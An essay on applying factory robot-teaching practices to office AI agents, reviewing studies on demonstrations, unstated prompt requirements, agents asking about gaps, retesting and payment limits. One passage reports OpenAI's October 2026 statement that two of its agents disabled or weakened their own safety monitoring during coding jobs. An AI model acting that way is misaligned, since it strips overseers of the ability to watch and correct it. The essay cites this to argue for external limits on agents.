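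However, each demonstration in the 33-task test showed the same task the agent then had to do. A stronger agent had recorded it, and people had removed its detours. The test shows that the agent could follow a procedure, but not that it knew which parts would apply to another case. On a separate set of 30 tasks, guidance raised the average score from 40.3% to 65.8%, but the agent did worse on four of them.

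*UI-Mate* also pairs 45 tasks with human recordings of related but different tasks. The team has tried only ten of these pairs and considers the results too unstable for a main finding. A recording that covers one invoice, for example, doesn't show what to do with five. The recordings produced an overall gain in this pilot when the team repeated the demonstrated segment to match the number of items in the new task.

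*Work2Skill* provides better evidence on changed tasks. People recorded 350 computer tasks, and a language model turned each recording into a skill. The researchers then changed details of 64 tasks, such as the destination, date and seat preference of a flight booking, and had agents reuse the original skills.

| Agent | Original task, no skill | Original task, with skill | Changed task, no skill | Changed task, with skill |
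|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.2% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |

On the changed tasks, the skills helped each agent complete six more of the 64. The gain is modest but unlikely to be due to chance, since two smaller models also improved. The model that wrote the skills had the written task as well as the recording, which helped it separate the goal from the details. With only the recording of the printer invoice, it would have had less information for making that distinction.

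Demonstrations seem to help most when the instruction is vague. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks in Google Slides. On 43 vague tasks, such as making a slide look more professional, the model passed 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with a plain list of recorded actions, and 90.7% when the list was divided into named subgoals. On 42 precisely described tasks, no kind of demonstration helped.

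The first comparison is fairly convincing, because six tasks improved with the grouped demonstrations and none got worse. Grouping beat a plain list by only two tasks. Xing, Lin and Lieberman also found that marking which values were specific to the task, such as a font size, did not help. But each demonstration already contained suitable values for its task, so the agent never had to replace one. Their experiment has the same limitation as replaying a robot's motion with every object left in place.

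People may also find it easier to show a preference than to write it down. In *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025), 12 participants taught a web agent by demonstration, by prompt and by building a workflow manually. They preferred demonstration for exploratory tasks with implicit goals, and it captured their intentions better than the other methods. They could also edit the resulting workflow, so the advantage doesn't come from the recording alone.

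### What prompts leave unsaid

The worker could skip the recording and write "process the new invoices". In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models fill in what such a prompt omits. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They then wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the output against all of them.

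In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary, reaching that level in 70.7% of cases, compared with only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather when it matters. The approval rule is also conditional, and a general model has even less basis for guessing it because each firm sets its own.

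A model that correctly guessed an unstated requirement could also stop meeting it after an update. When a newer version replaced an older one, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who had not written that requirement down would have had little reason to check it.

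Stating every requirement in the prompt caused a different problem. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the rate per requirement fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. If the errors were independent, GPT-4o would meet all 19 only about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁹). These models are old, and current ones can probably follow longer lists. But following instructions better would not help them guess a firm's private rules.

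### Whether agents notice a gap and ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognise missing information. They introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing details, making requests ambiguous or adding contradictions. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those that addressed one of the gaps.

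The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts and the share of gaps it resolved by asking.

| Model | Database, all information given | Database, had to ask | Gaps resolved | Programming, all information given | Programming, had to ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
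| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

Success fell so far partly because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. If each gap were resolved independently, a model that resolves 61% of gaps would resolve all four in a task only about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models could rarely solve by guessing. The results are good evidence that these agents overlook gaps, but they exaggerate how often an omission would ruin ordinary work.

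Agents could not have asked all their questions at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The worker's agent might likewise discover only halfway through that a supplier has two accounts.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) also found that models struggle to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones, although interacting with a user improved their performance by up to 74% when information was missing. Training may help too. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it became better at both asking questions and completing tasks, including in the domain where it had not trained.

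An agent can reach the correct result by guessing. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents see what a user is doing from a first-person view and carry out requests on websites. In 69 of 78 successful runs, the agent made its final choice while at least two interpretations still called for different choices. One user asked for the candy right next to a blue bag, and several agents added a product to the basket without asking which one the user meant. A test that counted only correct baskets would have missed these guesses, just as a stop on a conveyor can hide the fact that a robot is using the wrong reference.

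### Varying the examples

The argument for varying features that shouldn't matter applies fully to agents, because it is about what any set of examples can show. In the invoice example, the worker would choose recordings that differ in one feature at a time, instead of recording whatever arrives that morning.

There is little direct evidence on how much this helps agents. *Work2Skill* varied the tasks after teaching but learned each skill from one recording. *AgentSWE* (2026) offers indirect support. Coding agents asked to build other agents often fitted the cases they could see but failed to meet the requirement on new ones.

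The experiments on shortcut learning in robot policies offer only an analogy for office agents. Those policies were trained on many demonstrations, whereas an office agent usually reads one recording and interprets it with general knowledge. It may rule out the "third line" reading immediately, so it could need fewer examples than a robot does.

An office's records also contain hundreds of processed invoices, a source of variation that most factories lack. The agent could check which of them went to the manager, but this works only if the features varied independently. If every new supplier had sent a large bill and every established one a small bill, the agent couldn't tell from the records whether the type of supplier or the amount triggers approval.

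### Stating the relevant features

In a study by Yang and colleagues, models met requirements considerably more often when the prompt stated them. Anthropic warns users of its browser extension that ambiguous terms can make the same task produce different results each time, and suggests adding specific criteria.

The worker could write: "The supplier and amount change each time. Choose the oldest unpaid invoice. Get approval above €500. Stop if the bank account differs from our records." This resembles filling in a robot's skill template, but nobody has to build the template first.

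However, a prompt does not constrain an agent as reliably as a setting constrains a robot. When an operator enters 10 newtons, a controller measures the force and corrects it many times a second. An agent has to interpret "above €500" each time it runs, and the phrase may not make clear whether tax is included. The agent may also miss the rule in a long prompt.

That makes it worth choosing which requirements to state. When Yang and colleagues used an algorithm to select which ones to include, prompts became 41 to 45% shorter and accuracy rose by 3.8% on average. The worker needs to state the threshold, but she can leave out the instruction to read the total at the bottom of the page.

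### Asking when the readings diverge

An agent that followed this practice would list the rules that fit the recording and apply each one to the next invoice without paying anything. A €900 equipment bill from a new supplier needs approval under all eight rules, so the agent doesn't need to ask which rule is intended. The €120 paper bill needs approval under some rules but not others, so the agent should ask before continuing.

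Agents have an advantage over most robots because they can describe possible interpretations in ordinary language and include ones that no engineer listed. But they can compare only the interpretations they think of, and the results of Trinh and colleagues suggest that they miss many. The idea for this kind of trigger comes from comparing the predictions of a robot's reference frames. None of these studies tested it, so its value for agents is still a guess.

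Questions also take time, and *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that many users don't want to watch an agent as it works. Like a robot, an agent should ask when it expects the answer to save more time than the interruption takes. If a wrong payment takes 30 minutes to reverse, a question takes one minute, and one answer in ten still leads to an error, asking saves time on average once the agent's chance of error without asking exceeds about 13%. The agent needs a realistic estimate of that chance to apply this rule.

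### Testing again after each change

Factories remeasure contact forces when someone changes a robot's program. Agents need retesting at least as often, since the model, the written skill and the websites can all change. The regressions after model updates directly support this, and Anthropic advises users to test after each significant change to a skill.

The firm could keep 20 old invoices with known correct outcomes, including a duplicate, one with a changed bank account and one just under the threshold. After every change, it would run the agent on them in a copy of the accounting system. Twenty correct results are weak evidence of reliability, as they are in a robot's acceptance test, but the firm could run 300 invoices overnight. Testing a robot takes longer and requires physical parts.

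The analogy with factories is weaker for noticing changes, because a robot's program normally stays the same until someone edits it, whereas a provider can update a hosted model without the user doing anything. The firm would have to run its tests on a schedule as well, or use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct result. *UI-Mate* generated automatic checks for its training tasks and filtered out those that failed on a reference solution. An audit found that about 18% of the remaining checks didn't match their instructions, often because they were too strict. A check can also be too lenient. For example, one that only confirms that the invoice was paid would pass an agent that skipped the manager.

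### Limiting the consequences separately

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

For the invoice, the firm could give the agent an account that can prepare payments but cannot release any above €500. Like the separate safety controller in a robot cell, the bank or the accounting system would enforce the limit, and the agent could not change it. If the agent misunderstood the recording, the loss would then be limited.

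Some products already separate permission from instruction. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that waits for the user before purchases, financial actions and anything irreversible, and lets a company's administrators choose which sites it may visit. However, users can also let the extension act without asking. Anthropic tells users to review each request closely, which becomes difficult after dozens of similar requests.

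This is probably the most valuable of the five practices, because it doesn't depend on the agent understanding the task. However, money is a poorer measure of harm than force. A limit of €500 per payment would allow ten payments of €490, so the firm also needs a daily limit, but a €400 payment to a fraudster is within both. Risk assessment for a robot cell can start from speeds, forces and the places where a person might stand, whereas the harm from an email or payment depends largely on who receives it.

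### How far the comparison holds

The strongest objection to applying factory methods to AI agents is that they work because the setting hardly changes. Bosch fixed its motor parts in place, and Siemens added lights to keep the scene constant. But a worker may ask an agent to process an invoice, plan a trip and rewrite a presentation on the same morning. Spending three hours on preparing examples and tests is reasonable for a firm that processes 1,000 invoices, since it adds about 11 seconds per invoice, but it is far too long for a single trip.

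The division therefore falls within office work, between routine and one-off tasks. Routine jobs such as processing invoices can support varied examples and a permanent test set. For one-off tasks, the worker can still state what matters, answer the agent's questions and restrict what it may do.

Success is also harder to measure. A force sensor can detect that a board was pressed too lightly, and accounting software can check whether an approval exists, but no sensor can measure whether a slide looks professional. Xing, Lin and Lieberman counted a vague task as passed if the agent made any of several reasonable changes, which is sensible for a benchmark but would not satisfy a user who wanted a particular one.

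The last physical difference is that the fence around a robot cell keeps most mistakes inside a known space, while an agent with an email account can reach almost anyone. A test copy of the software or a restricted account provides part of the same protection, but the agent eventually has to work outside it to be useful.

Agents, however, have a large advantage over robots in filling in what demonstrations leave out. A robot that saw a worker press a board onto its pins could not look up how hard to press unless someone had connected it to that information. An agent can search the firm's purchasing policy and find the approval rule before it has seen any examples. It can also use general knowledge to infer that an invoice's total matters more than its place in a list.

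This helps less with unwritten customs. *Work2Skill* gives the example of "submit my reimbursement", which doesn't specify which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach or what to check first. If the purchasing policy requires approval only for "large invoices", the agent still has to ask what counts as large.
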